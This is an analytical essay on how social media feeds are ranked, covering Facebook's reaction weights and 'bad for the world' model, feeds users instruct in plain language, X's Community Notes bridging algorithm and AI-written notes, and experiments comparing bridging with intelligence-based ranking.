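Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to four likes in 2018 and to 1.5 likes in 2020. For a long time it declined to treat anger differently from love. Staff who urged caution did not want to judge people's emotions, and one colleague noted that posts which arouse anger might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. That is a fair point, but counting an angry face as four likes was also a judgement. In September 2020 Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity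 on Facebook did not change.

Another proposed fix was to give less weight to "downstream MSI", a term in the ranking formula that raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Reducing its weight for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but a wider launch still depended on its effect on MSI, the measure that had caused the problem. An employee who briefed him wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

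When Facebook's systems considered a post harmful, Facebook could demote it by halving its score. This was usually enough, since the average post scored a few hundred. But in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Those posts would stay at the top of the feed even after being demoted.

### Good or bad for the world

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", a measure that did not depend on interpreting clicks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding from this work that widely seen posts were rated worse. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that a team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and used it to demote those posts.

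The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The team described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". In a second version, the team demoted more posts, but each less strongly. More objectionable content stayed in the feed than with the first version, and neither visits nor time spent fell. Facebook kept the second version. A spokesman said the company never makes a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent.

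Meaningful social interactions and "bad for the world" failed in different ways. The points for meaningful interaction were a poor measure because a bitter argument could earn as many as a good conversation. The measure got worse once publishers and political parties adapted to it, an example of Goodhart's law. Better weights could help without the company giving anything up, as changing the weight of the angry reaction showed, but Facebook took almost three years to act on the employee's warning.

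The "bad for the world" model may have measured what it was meant to, since users told Facebook what they thought of posts and the demotions reduced objectionable content. But users might also call an accurate report of a massacre, or an argument from the party they oppose, bad for the world, and Roose and colleagues do not report how the team checked for this. Facebook weakened the model because visits fell, not because it had found such errors, and a more accurate model might have reduced visits just as much.

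Roose and colleagues don't report how far visits fell, and it is unclear whether the fall hurt users. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people may visit less because the feed has become less valuable to them or because it has become less tempting. Asking users whether they missed those visits would have helped to distinguish the two. If the feed had simply become less tempting, only Facebook lost out, and the remedy would have been for someone with authority to accept that loss.

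### Facebook's reply

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" from leaked material and of attributing false motives to the company. He argued that some researchers' proposals have costs that outweigh their benefits, so declining to adopt one doesn't mean ignoring the research. He is right that one employee's memo is not a finding of the whole company. But his specific corrections concern vaccines and research on well-being, and he does not dispute the points or the experiments on the feed.

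Zuckerberg defended the 2018 change in a note quoted by ABC News (2021). He said Facebook had shown fewer viral videos, knowing that people would spend less time on the site, because research suggested this was right for their well-being. He called the idea that Facebook deliberately promotes anger for profit "deeply illogical", since advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content. The documents partly support him. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform did fall, as Facebook had predicted. But according to a 2019 internal note that Metz cites, the change increased daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed. Both accounts may be accurate, since total time can fall while time in the feed rises, but the change was less of a sacrifice than Zuckerberg suggested.

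He also asked why polarization was rising in the United States while it stayed flat or fell in many countries that use social media just as heavily. Experiments around the 2020 election give him some support. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, changes to users' feeds greatly altered what they saw but had no substantive effect on polarization. These experiments can't test the complaint from Poland and Spain, because changing some users' feeds for a while gives a political party no reason to change what it writes.

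### What Meta says the feed is for in 2026

Meta, Facebook's owner, has since moved the feed's focus away from friends and family. In 2022 it renamed the main feed Home and described it as a place to "discover new content", including posts from accounts people don't follow (Fortune, 2022). It also showed people less news and politics. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts by 40 news organisations fell by 78% over that period, while reactions to other pages rose. Meta reversed the policy in 2025, when it also ended third-party fact-checking in the United States.

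Meta now says Facebook's goal is to show people posts from "the people, interests, and ideas that you find valuable", whether or not they already know the source. In *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, Meta says it ranks posts from friends and followed accounts by what each user will find "most valuable and relevant". This brings back relevance, the goal that Zuckerberg dropped in 2018. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* says posts from other accounts are ranked by what a person is most likely to be interested in or engage with. When Meta introduced controls that let users instruct the feed in their own words, it said Facebook is at its best when it helps people do more of "what you're actually into".

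Stated preferences have some influence. Meta surveys users on whether posts were worth their time and trains models to predict the answers. It also still predicts whether a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post, one of more than a hundred predictions it makes. Meta counts comments, likes, reactions and shares as meaningful interaction, and now also counts time spent viewing the post, which can be the passive consumption the 2018 change was supposed to discourage.

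## Feeds that users instruct in their own words

Meta's rankers infer what people want from surveys that reach few users and from behaviour that is easy to misread. Since late 2025 the company has also let users say what they want in plain language. Bluesky, a smaller social network, goes further by letting some users describe a whole feed. Both features rely on language models, which can assess each post against a request like "less stressful news".

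### What users can change

Instagram launched a control called "Your Algorithm" in the United States in December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). It shows users a summary of the topics Instagram has inferred they like and lets them type in others. Meta extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, pointed out that users cannot ask the main-feed version for more posts from the accounts they follow.

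Facebook's version also keeps a list of topics, and it accepts requests in the user's own words. When someone taps "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may ask what they disliked. Meta says recommendations adapt within the same session.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can request temporary changes to their feeds. Meta based the feature on users' joke posts that began "Dear Threads algo". Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a public post beginning "Dear Algo" changes the writer's feed for three days, and that anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed too. In June 2026 Meta added "Your Algo", which keeps requests private and lets users choose a duration of one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution*.

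All these requests adjust a ranker that otherwise works as before. Instagram's ranker scores about 500 posts by their predicted value to the user and sorts them by score, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. Threads applies Meta's quality and integrity rules, then ranks posts by predicted value, using past engagement as one of its signals. Users can ask for more baseball, but they can't tell the ranker to stop using predictions. The closest they can get is a separate chronological feed of the accounts they follow. Meta doesn't make that feed the default because people then "use the app a lot less", according to a post by Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, quoted in Leech's *How to train your algorithm*.

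Bluesky's Attie builds a new feed from a user's description instead of adjusting an existing one. The user might ask for electronic music from people in their network, and a coding agent, a language model that writes software, creates a feed to match. Attie opened as an invitation-only test in a separate app. Bluesky plans to make Attie's feeds available in other apps that use the same open protocol, according to heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*.

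### From a sentence to a new order

In *Shape Your Feed*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind that they built at Meta and tested in an unnamed app. Suppose the resident of the town arguing about its main street writes, "More facts about the closure, no more jokes about the mayor." A language model first identifies one wish and one aversion in the message. It then updates a written profile of the resident's likes and dislikes by merging duplicates, strengthening interests that keep coming up, deleting entries that contradict the new request, and adding related interests, which here might include road safety.

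The new interest triggers a search for posts about the closure. A lightweight model estimates how likely the resident is to engage with each result, and the system stores those with the highest scores. So the system still uses predicted engagement to choose among posts on the requested topic.

When the feed next loads, the system mixes some of the stored posts with the usual candidates. A small language model scores each post against the profile, giving negative scores to disliked material. The system drops posts that score below a threshold and sorts the rest by

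final score = α × match with the profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The table takes its engagement figures from the preference column of the earlier example. The match scores are invented, and the threshold is −0.5.

| Post | Match | Engagement | Score if α = 0.1 | Score if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vehicle counts | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| B: the neighbour | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
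| C: the shopkeeper | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| D: the mayor | −0.8 | 0.30 | dropped | dropped |

The joke disappears in both cases, but the vehicle counts the resident asked for come first only if α is above about 0.11. Meta chooses α, which sets how much the resident's words count, and Xu and colleagues do not give the value Meta uses.

The matching model makes a fair number of mistakes. It was right on 95.8% of 1,029 examples labelled by people, but this overstates how well it finds matches, because only about one example in twelve was a match. It found about three-quarters of the matches, and about a quarter of the posts it marked as matches were not. Even so, the model seems to capture information from users' requests that the company had not extracted from their behaviour. The ordinary ranker predicts whether a user will tap "Show Less", but its high-end predictions were almost the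 same for posts that fitted the user's stated wishes (0.208) and posts that did not (0.199).

In a trial lasting several months with adults in the United States and Canada, the full system reduced dislikes by 2.74% and dismissals by 1.70%. Neither fell significantly when the team added only the new feedback buttons, without the reranking, so the gain came from acting on the feedback. Nobody in this trial typed a sentence, because the team kept the comparison clean by limiting it to buttons on which a language model had written possible reasons for a reaction, such as a sub-topic or a style. The trial therefore tests the later steps of the process and provides little evidence about the first. Xu and colleagues don't report asking users whether they liked the new feed better.

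### What people forget to ask for

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 American crowd workers each write a description of a feed they would like. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, topics, and qualities such as tone. The other half wrote a second description, with written advice to think about the same things. A system built a feed from each description using a pool of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants compared their two feeds.

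| How participants made the second feed | Preferred second | No preference | Preferred first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Writing again with advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and 50% of those in their first feeds, and the share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. The interviews often turned up basic details that people had left out. One person had asked for scores and news from "different sports" and got mostly soccer, but cared about American leagues and mixed martial arts. Another wanted to know what was happening in "my community" but hadn't said where that was.

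Written advice to think about the same things hardly helped. People seem to need a specific question, or an unwanted post, before they notice what they left out. Longer descriptions can also cause problems. Some participants found their interview feeds repetitive. One Star Wars fan got posts that had nothing to do with Star Wars, probably because the extra preferences had diluted the main one and the pool held too few posts that met them all. The interviews also seem to have made people fussier, since those who had one gave lower ratings even to the posts in their first feeds.

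Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, in *Pilot*, looked at how people combine several controls. Ten people tried three sets of controls on live Bluesky posts, with the same ranker behind all of them:

- The first set had buttons on each post for seeing more or less like it.
- The second added keyword and author filters, plain-language requests, and a visible list of stored preferences.
- The third added matching by meaning, adjustable weights, clickable topics inside posts, explanations and an undo history.

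The buttons recorded a judgement without the reason for it. One participant rejected posts in a language they could not read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Keywords often failed too. A participant who wanted opinion pieces noted that they are rarely labelled as opinion. The clickable topics helped more, because people could point to the part of a post they meant.

Six of the ten participants wanted more variety, more balance or a few unfamiliar posts. One wanted their instructions not to apply to about 10% of the feed. None of the six could ask for what they wanted directly, because every control in the study acted on kinds of post rather than on the list as a whole. The formula in *Shape Your Feed* has the same limit, because it scores each post separately by its fit with the profile.

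### Who uses the controls, and when

Most older controls attracted only a few percent of users, according to Stray and colleagues. The new ones may attract more, since typing a wish is easier than hunting through settings. However, Social Media Today predicted that people won't use Instagram's control, though it offered no figures. Xu and colleagues concede that few users volunteer feedback and that the rest will mostly get the ordinary ranking.

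Even in a paid study of feed controls by Goyal and colleagues, only four of the ten participants wrote a plain-language request when they had the full set of controls, while nine used the buttons. Five said that curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one. Another would make the effort for research papers but not for travel or food. Ten people, most of them in science or engineering, are too few to show how common this reluctance is, but they were probably keener on controls than most users.

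Low use does not show that people are happy with their feeds. One of the young adults interviewed by Kim and colleagues complained that existing tools are hidden in settings. A single request might also have lasting benefits, so counting requests could understate their value. But if most people never make one, the company's default still determines what they see.

Users' wishes also change. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that a person might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. Letting instructions expire suits a request for posts about tonight's game, but someone who wants less stressful news permanently has to renew the request every week. In a permanent profile, old or hasty instructions pile up and combine in ways the user never intended, a problem Goyal and colleagues call "preference debt". One participant expected to spoil their own feed with quick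 reactions and then edit the stored preferences every couple of days to repair it.

Typed requests also may not express what people really want. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, a request may come from the impulsive system 1 rather than the reflective system 2. At breakfast, someone may ask Facebook for less gossip, then at midnight ask for more, and Facebook will act on the second request at once.

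### Choosing topics and choosing values

Meta's controls mainly let users choose topics. If the resident asks for more about the main street, the engineer's vehicle counts and the joke about the mayor may both qualify, and the joke has the higher predicted engagement. The resident has chosen the subject, but the ranker still determines whether truth or amusement takes priority.

Users can also express values in their own words. Xu and colleagues want their system to handle requests such as "less clickbait". Popowski and colleagues used an interview to turn one person's wish for unbiased news into a page of instructions that favoured calm posts with sources and penalised partisan framing. But a language model then had to decide which posts were partisan. Participants rated how much they liked the posts, so the results don't show whether that person's news was less biased.

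Kim and colleagues measured the gap between the news young adults say they want and the news they engage with. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed.

In the interviews, participants chose an imaginary person (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built that person's feed from 15 posts. They talked mostly about balance and accuracy, and only five brought up entertainment. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random feeds did, and mixed political viewpoints about as much as that ranking did. This seems encouraging after Milli and colleagues found that the posts people asked for included fewer from the other side. The two results may be compatible, though, because Kim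 and colleagues' participants were choosing for somebody else, and people might well want balance in other people's feeds but agreement in their own.

Users may also struggle to apply the values they want. Two participants wanted educational, trustworthy feeds but did not know which outlets were reliable, and they ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement-based ranker would. Another hesitated over a post that seemed accurate but was likely to set the parties against each other. A request for "accurate and civil" posts leaves the system to decide which matters more when the two conflict.

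### Having a say, and harming others

The simplest defence of these controls is that people should have a say in what they see, even when they use it badly. Mosseri, quoted by Social Media Today, argues that people once had that say through choosing whom to follow, until recommendations took over and the tool "quietly stopped working". He thinks people feel uneasy partly because social media is "happening to them rather than being shaped by them". This argument seems right, and it would hold even if instructed feeds scored no better in a survey. It also makes the gap that Bell noticed rather awkward, because a request for more posts from followed accounts would restore some of the say that Mosseri says people lost.

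A second defence of these feeds is that users can correct mistakes. When a ranker infers preferences from behaviour and takes an angry reply for enthusiasm, the user normally can't see the inference, let alone delete it. In the *Pilot* study, one participant emptied their feed by excluding a dietary term, then got the posts back by switching the rule from matching the word to matching its meaning. Participants' trust depended less on how much they could express than on whether the system visibly did what they had asked. Visible compliance is harder to achieve when a company blends requests with predicted engagement. If the vehicle counts stay in second place, the resident can't tell whether the model misunderstood the request or Meta set α too low.

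Neither defence answers the objection that a feed can please its user and still harm other people. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that rankers can do damage even when they succeed in showing people what they like. Someone could ask for rumours about a neighbour, or for posts that make a minority look dangerous, and be delighted with the result. A satisfaction survey would count this as a success, because only the reader fills it in. Meta's rules would catch some of these posts, but plenty of cruel or misleading material breaks no rule. Requests could also change what people write. If enough users ask for attacks on the other party, politicians have a reason to supply them, as the Polish and Spanish parties said they did when Facebook rewarded comments.

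Kim and colleagues' participants did think about such effects when they designed a feed for someone else. Several left out posts that they thought would spread fear or hostility, and one allowed some entertainment but excluded "throwing insults back and forth". A person typing a request for their own feed may never consider these effects, and none of these controls prompts them to.

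## Truth in Community Notes and in ranking for accuracy

A user can ask for accurate posts, but somebody still has to work out which posts are accurate. A company has roughly three options. It can rank posts from trusted sources higher, demote posts that fact-checkers reject, or ask a crowd of users to judge.

Facebook kept internal scores for the quality of publishers' journalism, which normally counted for little in the feed. Roose and colleagues reported that Facebook gave these scores more weight shortly after the American election of November 2020, which made outlets such as CNN more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Scoring sources takes little work, because one score covers everything a publisher posts. But a single score misses a good outlet's mistakes and a bad outlet's accurate stories, and it doesn't help with posts by ordinary people.

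Fact-checkers judge individual claims instead. Facebook began working with them in December 2016. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) reports that when they rated a post false, altered or partly false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and attached the fact-check. When Zuckerberg ended the arrangement in the United States in January 2025, he said that fact-checkers were "too politically biased and have destroyed more trust than they've created". Meta replaced them with notes that users write and rate, modelled on X's Community Notes. The Community Notes algorithm decides only whether a correction appears beneath a post, and does not move the post down the feed as a fact-check did.

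The volunteers who write notes also rely on the professional fact-checkers they replaced. Stewart and colleagues cite research finding that at least 5% of English notes on X linked to a professional fact-checker. In another study they cite, 12% of notes that cited a professional fact-check gained enough agreement to appear, compared with 8.3% of all notes. Meta was one of the fact-checkers' two largest sources of income in 2024, so ending its contracts with them may leave note writers with fewer fact-checks to cite.

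### How a note gets shown

X launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first X showed a note if at least 84% of its raters called it helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). People tended to approve of notes from their own political side, so a side with enough raters could get its notes shown. At the end of February 2022 X switched to a statistical model that favours notes approved by people who usually disagree. This is bridging based on agreement between opponents, rather than on a conciliatory style of writing.

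The model predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is. Each rater and each note also has a factor, which is its position on a single line. The model places two raters close together if they have rated the same notes alike, and uses no data on their politics. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their factors is positive and raises the predicted rating. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model accounts for raters' generosity and for which side of zero raters and notes are on. X shows a note if its intercept is above about 0.40 and it meets some further conditions. It labels a note not helpful if the intercept is −0.08 or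 below.

The model finds these values by minimising its squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty as 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty is heavier on intercepts, the model tends to attribute approval to shared viewpoint rather than to the note's quality when the ratings are ambiguous.

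Suppose ten people rate two notes. Based on their ratings of other notes, the model has given a larger camp of eight a factor of 1 and a smaller camp of two a factor of −1. All ten are equally generous, with rater intercepts of zero, and the overall mean is 0.30. The larger camp all rate Note P helpful, and the smaller camp both rate it unhelpful. Note Q gets six helpful and two unhelpful ratings from the larger camp, and one helpful and one somewhat helpful rating from the smaller.

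| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating in the larger camp | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average rating in the smaller camp | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Average of all ten ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Note intercept | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

Note P has the higher average and would win a simple vote. But when the camps are equally far from zero, the note intercept is roughly the midpoint between the two camps' averages, minus the overall mean, so the larger camp gets no extra weight. For P this is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. For Q it is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, which the penalty reduces to 0.44.

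If the smaller camp had not rated P, no one could tell from the ratings whether P was good or merely partisan. The model penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it would attribute most of the approval to viewpoint and give P an intercept of only 0.12. New raters are a weak point in this defence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model treats new raters as close to neutral until it has enough of their ratings, and approval from apparently neutral raters raises the intercept most.

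### When agreement across camps tracks truth

The argument for this method is that if two groups with opposite biases both accept a correction, neither bias explains why. The argument is good if raters notice whether a note is accurate and the two groups don't share mistakes. If both groups believe the same myth, they may approve a false note. A true correction can also be rejected because it is too unwelcome to one group. For example, opponents of the closure might call a note correcting the shopkeeper's figures unhelpful, however good its sources were.

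The method also depends on who counts as neutral, which the ratings don't determine. In the worked example, the camps' factors were 1 and −1. Suppose instead that the larger camp is at 0 and the smaller at −2, and that each note's factor is added to its intercept. The prediction for P in the smaller camp is then 0.30 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.50 = 0, as before, and the other predictions don't change either. But P's intercept is now 0.70 and Q's is 0.45, which reverses their order. On this reading, the eight people who liked P are neutral judges and the two who disliked it are extremists.

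Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that this is always possible. If two notes differ in leaning, some choice of neutral point reverses their order without changing any rating, so no method that uses ratings alone can guarantee the right order. Community Notes gives a single answer only because of its penalties. When the penalties are small, the method produces

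estimated quality = true quality + s × (average rater's ideology) × (note's leaning)

up to a constant that doesn't affect the order. Here s is between 0 and 1 and depends on the penalties. If the average rater leans one way, notes that lean the same way get too high a score. The method recovers the right order for every possible set of notes only if the average rater is neutral. The relative sizes of the penalties, which look like a technical detail, partly determine whose viewpoint counts as neutral.

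The proof assumes that ratings follow the model without noise, that the notes' leanings average out to zero, and that a note's leaning is unrelated to its quality. These conditions mostly favour the method. If one side's notes are more accurate on average, the last condition fails, and even a neutral pool of raters no longer guarantees the right order. Gamba and colleagues also ran simulations with 101 raters and 100 notes. The method came close to picking the best ten notes when the average rater was neutral, and did worse as the pool leaned further either way. When they generated ratings by three other rules, the method failed under two of them even with a neutral pool.

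Gamba and colleagues did not test real notes, so none of this shows that X's published notes are wrong. How much the problem matters depends on how far X's raters lean from neutral, which X can't tell from their ratings. X therefore needs outside information if it wants truth rather than the average rater's approval. Experts could check some notes to establish the neutral point, or the algorithm could take account of whether a note cites sources. X could also require high ratings from each side separately, which would make the result depend less on where neutral lies.

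The model also assumes that people disagree along a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested this in *Two Fault Lines* by refitting the basic model to X's public data and checking how well it predicted ratings they had held back. Adding a second line reduced the error by 6%, and adding a third made almost no difference. The first line roughly matches left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes on COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine lie furthest along it.

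The evidence for a second dimension is stronger than the evidence for this interpretation of it. When the researchers estimated raters' positions from other topics alone, a second dimension still helped to predict how people rated notes on COVID and Ukraine, but they couldn't confirm that it was the one they had labelled trust. Goyal, Arora and Goel worry that extra dimensions would mostly fit noise, since a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes. The COVID and Ukraine results seem to resolve this worry for the second dimension, but not for a third.

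Notes that divide raters along the second line are much less likely to be published. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were least divisive along the second line and 11.7% of the most divisive. Adding the second line to X's model would not get these notes published under the present rule, because the two-line model gives them intercepts that are just as low. To publish them, X would have to change the rule. Requiring agreement along both lines would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement along either would let more notes through. A note that cites a health agency to correct a claim about vaccines may be accurate and still go unpublished, because the people who most need the correction don't trust the agency.

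### Accuracy, delay and the notes nobody sees

The best evidence that the method selects accurate notes comes from medicine. In a 2024 study cited in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), medical professionals checked 205 notes related to COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate. The study covers only one topic, and its notes date from before X let AI systems write them.

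Whether the switch to bridging improved the notes is less clear. Bertani and colleagues asked ten people to judge the helpfulness of 80 notes from before the switch and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Contributors became less sharply divided into two camps, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. The division may have weakened because X had told contributors that one-sided support would no longer be enough, but other changes on the platform could also explain it.

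Bertani and colleagues cite research showing that posts with a visible Community Note get fewer reposts and that their authors are more likely to delete them. In Twitter's own survey, people who saw a helpful note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post.

Many of these benefits come too late. In earlier research, notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts came within about six hours. If reposting kept halving at that rate, about 95% of it would be over by the time the note appeared. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) found that the median time from writing a note to a verdict was about six hours between September 2025 and March 2026. This doesn't show that the system has become faster, because the newer figure leaves out the time before anyone wrote a note and all the notes that never got a verdict.

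Most Community Notes never become visible. Of the notes written since January 2024, 9.4% are currently rated helpful, which makes them visible, and 87.1% are still waiting for more ratings, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, whose figures run to June 2026. The share rated helpful has been falling since May 2024. Only about 13% of posts with at least one note have a visible one.

Many of the unpublished notes are accurate. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never appeared. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams, but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. Hardly anyone on either political side defends scams, so agreement between the sides is a good guide to truth about them. It is a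 poorer guide on subjects where political falsehoods do the most damage, because one side may gain from a falsehood and reject its correction.

Some notes fail simply because too few people rate them. X published 7.8% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but Greek notes typically had about half as many ratings, and the gap disappears after adjusting for that. Goyal, Arora and Goel propose reaching verdicts sooner by giving more weight to raters whose judgements, after removing the effect of ideology, match the quality scores derived from everyone's ratings. On notes with many ratings, their method matched the current method's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. They had no independent measure of truth, so accuracy here means only consistency with other ratings. More ratings or better weights would help notes that too few people have rated, but not notes that an entire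 ideological camp rejects.

Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 displayed notes, written between November 2022 and June 2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note became visible, with more support from people whose views resembled the author's and more negative ratings from people with opposing views. Removal may have been right for some of the notes, but accurate notes can disappear in this way too, because publication attracts opponents who had not rated them before.

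Under X's rule, a post therefore stays uncorrected if the correction is disputed. This protects users against a majority that wants to attach its opinions to its opponents' posts, and it is probably part of why people trust the notes. But Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If readers treat notes in the same way, a false post about an election may gain credibility when the crowd can't agree on a correction.

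### Notes written by AI

In July 2025 X opened the system to AI accounts, which scan posts and write notes automatically. Human volunteers still rate them. Purnell, writing for the R Street Institute, compared their notes with human ones over seven months:

| September 2025 to March 2026 | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share judged helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
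| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |

The 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of the notes but 13.9% of those that X showed. Raters praised the AI notes for their directness, sources and neutral tone, and most often complained that a note was unnecessary. AI output grew quickly. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the publication Indicator. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told Indicator that people "clearly value" these notes.

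More notes reach readers as a result, which helps because the system leaves most false posts uncorrected. But both of Purnell's success rates measure approval from raters in different camps, not accuracy. Language models may write better notes than volunteers, choose easier posts to correct, or write in a tone that offends nobody. Goodhart's law gives some reason for concern, because an operator can adjust a model over thousands of attempts towards whatever raters approve. Raters might prefer a smoothly written note with a subtle error to a blunt, correct one.

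AI notes also give a few anonymous operators a good deal of influence over which falsehoods X corrects. Human note writing was never evenly spread either, and since 2024 the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes. Volunteers can still reject AI notes, but they can only approve corrections that someone has written. Indicator found that the languages and topics of the AI notes reflected how the operators had set up their systems.

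### Agreement and accuracy as separate targets

Community Notes uses agreement as a proxy for truth, but agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose two people put the chance of an event at 20% and 60%, and it doesn't happen. If a discussion beforehand had led both to say 50%, they would have agreed, but their average forecast would have moved from 40% to 50%, further from the truth. If they had instead started at 30% and 50% and moved to 0% and 60%, they would have disagreed more, but their average would have improved from 40% to 30%. Some political theorists call this second outcome positive dissensus.

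Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people on both sides approve of. Jason Burton, a researcher on collective intelligence, proposed an alternative called intelligence-based ranking as part of a research agenda in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Amplification for Collective Intelligence*. It would promote posts likely to change beliefs in a way that makes a group's combined judgement more accurate. Since nobody knows the right answer to a forecast in advance, this kind of ranker also needs a proxy for accuracy.

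Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, compared the two approaches with engagement-based ranking in a miniature social network. They presented the experiment again in a 2026 paper of the same title at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. First, about 500 Americans voted up, voted down or passed on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts for July 2023, such as whether it would be the hottest July on record.

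Another 1,000 people, half of them liberal and half conservative, then stated their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts on each topic, and stated their beliefs again. One group saw random posts. The others saw posts chosen by one of four rules:

- Plain engagement chose the posts with the most votes of any kind, up or down.
- Personalized engagement chose the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
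- Bridging chose the posts with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes.
- Intelligence-based ranking added upvotes from the other side to passes from the reader's own side, and chose the posts with the highest totals. The idea was to show people "inconvenient facts" that their own side tends to overlook.

For each rule, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants. On the opinion topics, they measured consensus by how much the spread of beliefs shrank. On the forecasts, they measured how much closer the group's average belief moved to the outcome, and how much individual errors fell. The table gives the chance that a group under one rule did better than a group under another, averaged over three topics; 50% means no difference.

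| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence-based: group accuracy | Intelligence-based: individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | n/a | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | n/a | n/a |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalized engagement but less than every other rule, including random choice and intelligence-based ranking. Intelligence-based ranking may have done better than bridging because showing people the other side's favourite posts draws their beliefs together. On accuracy, intelligence-based ranking beat three of the alternatives but did clearly worse than plain engagement, whose posts participants found the least civil and the most emotional. The University of Copenhagen press release *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users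 form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that the intelligence algorithm improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking, but this is true only of personalized engagement.

These numbers don't show which rule a platform should adopt. Under plain engagement and bridging, everyone saw the same three posts on each topic, so the results on accuracy depend on which way nine posts argued about three forecasts. The percentages also don't measure uncertainty in the usual sense, because the researchers drew all the groups for each rule from the same 200 or so people. The version of bridging was crude, too. It favored an even ratio of upvotes regardless of their number, so a post with three from each side would rank above one with 100 from liberals and 80 from conservatives. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*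 stresses that the researchers deliberately used highly simplified algorithms and that the effects varied a good deal by topic.

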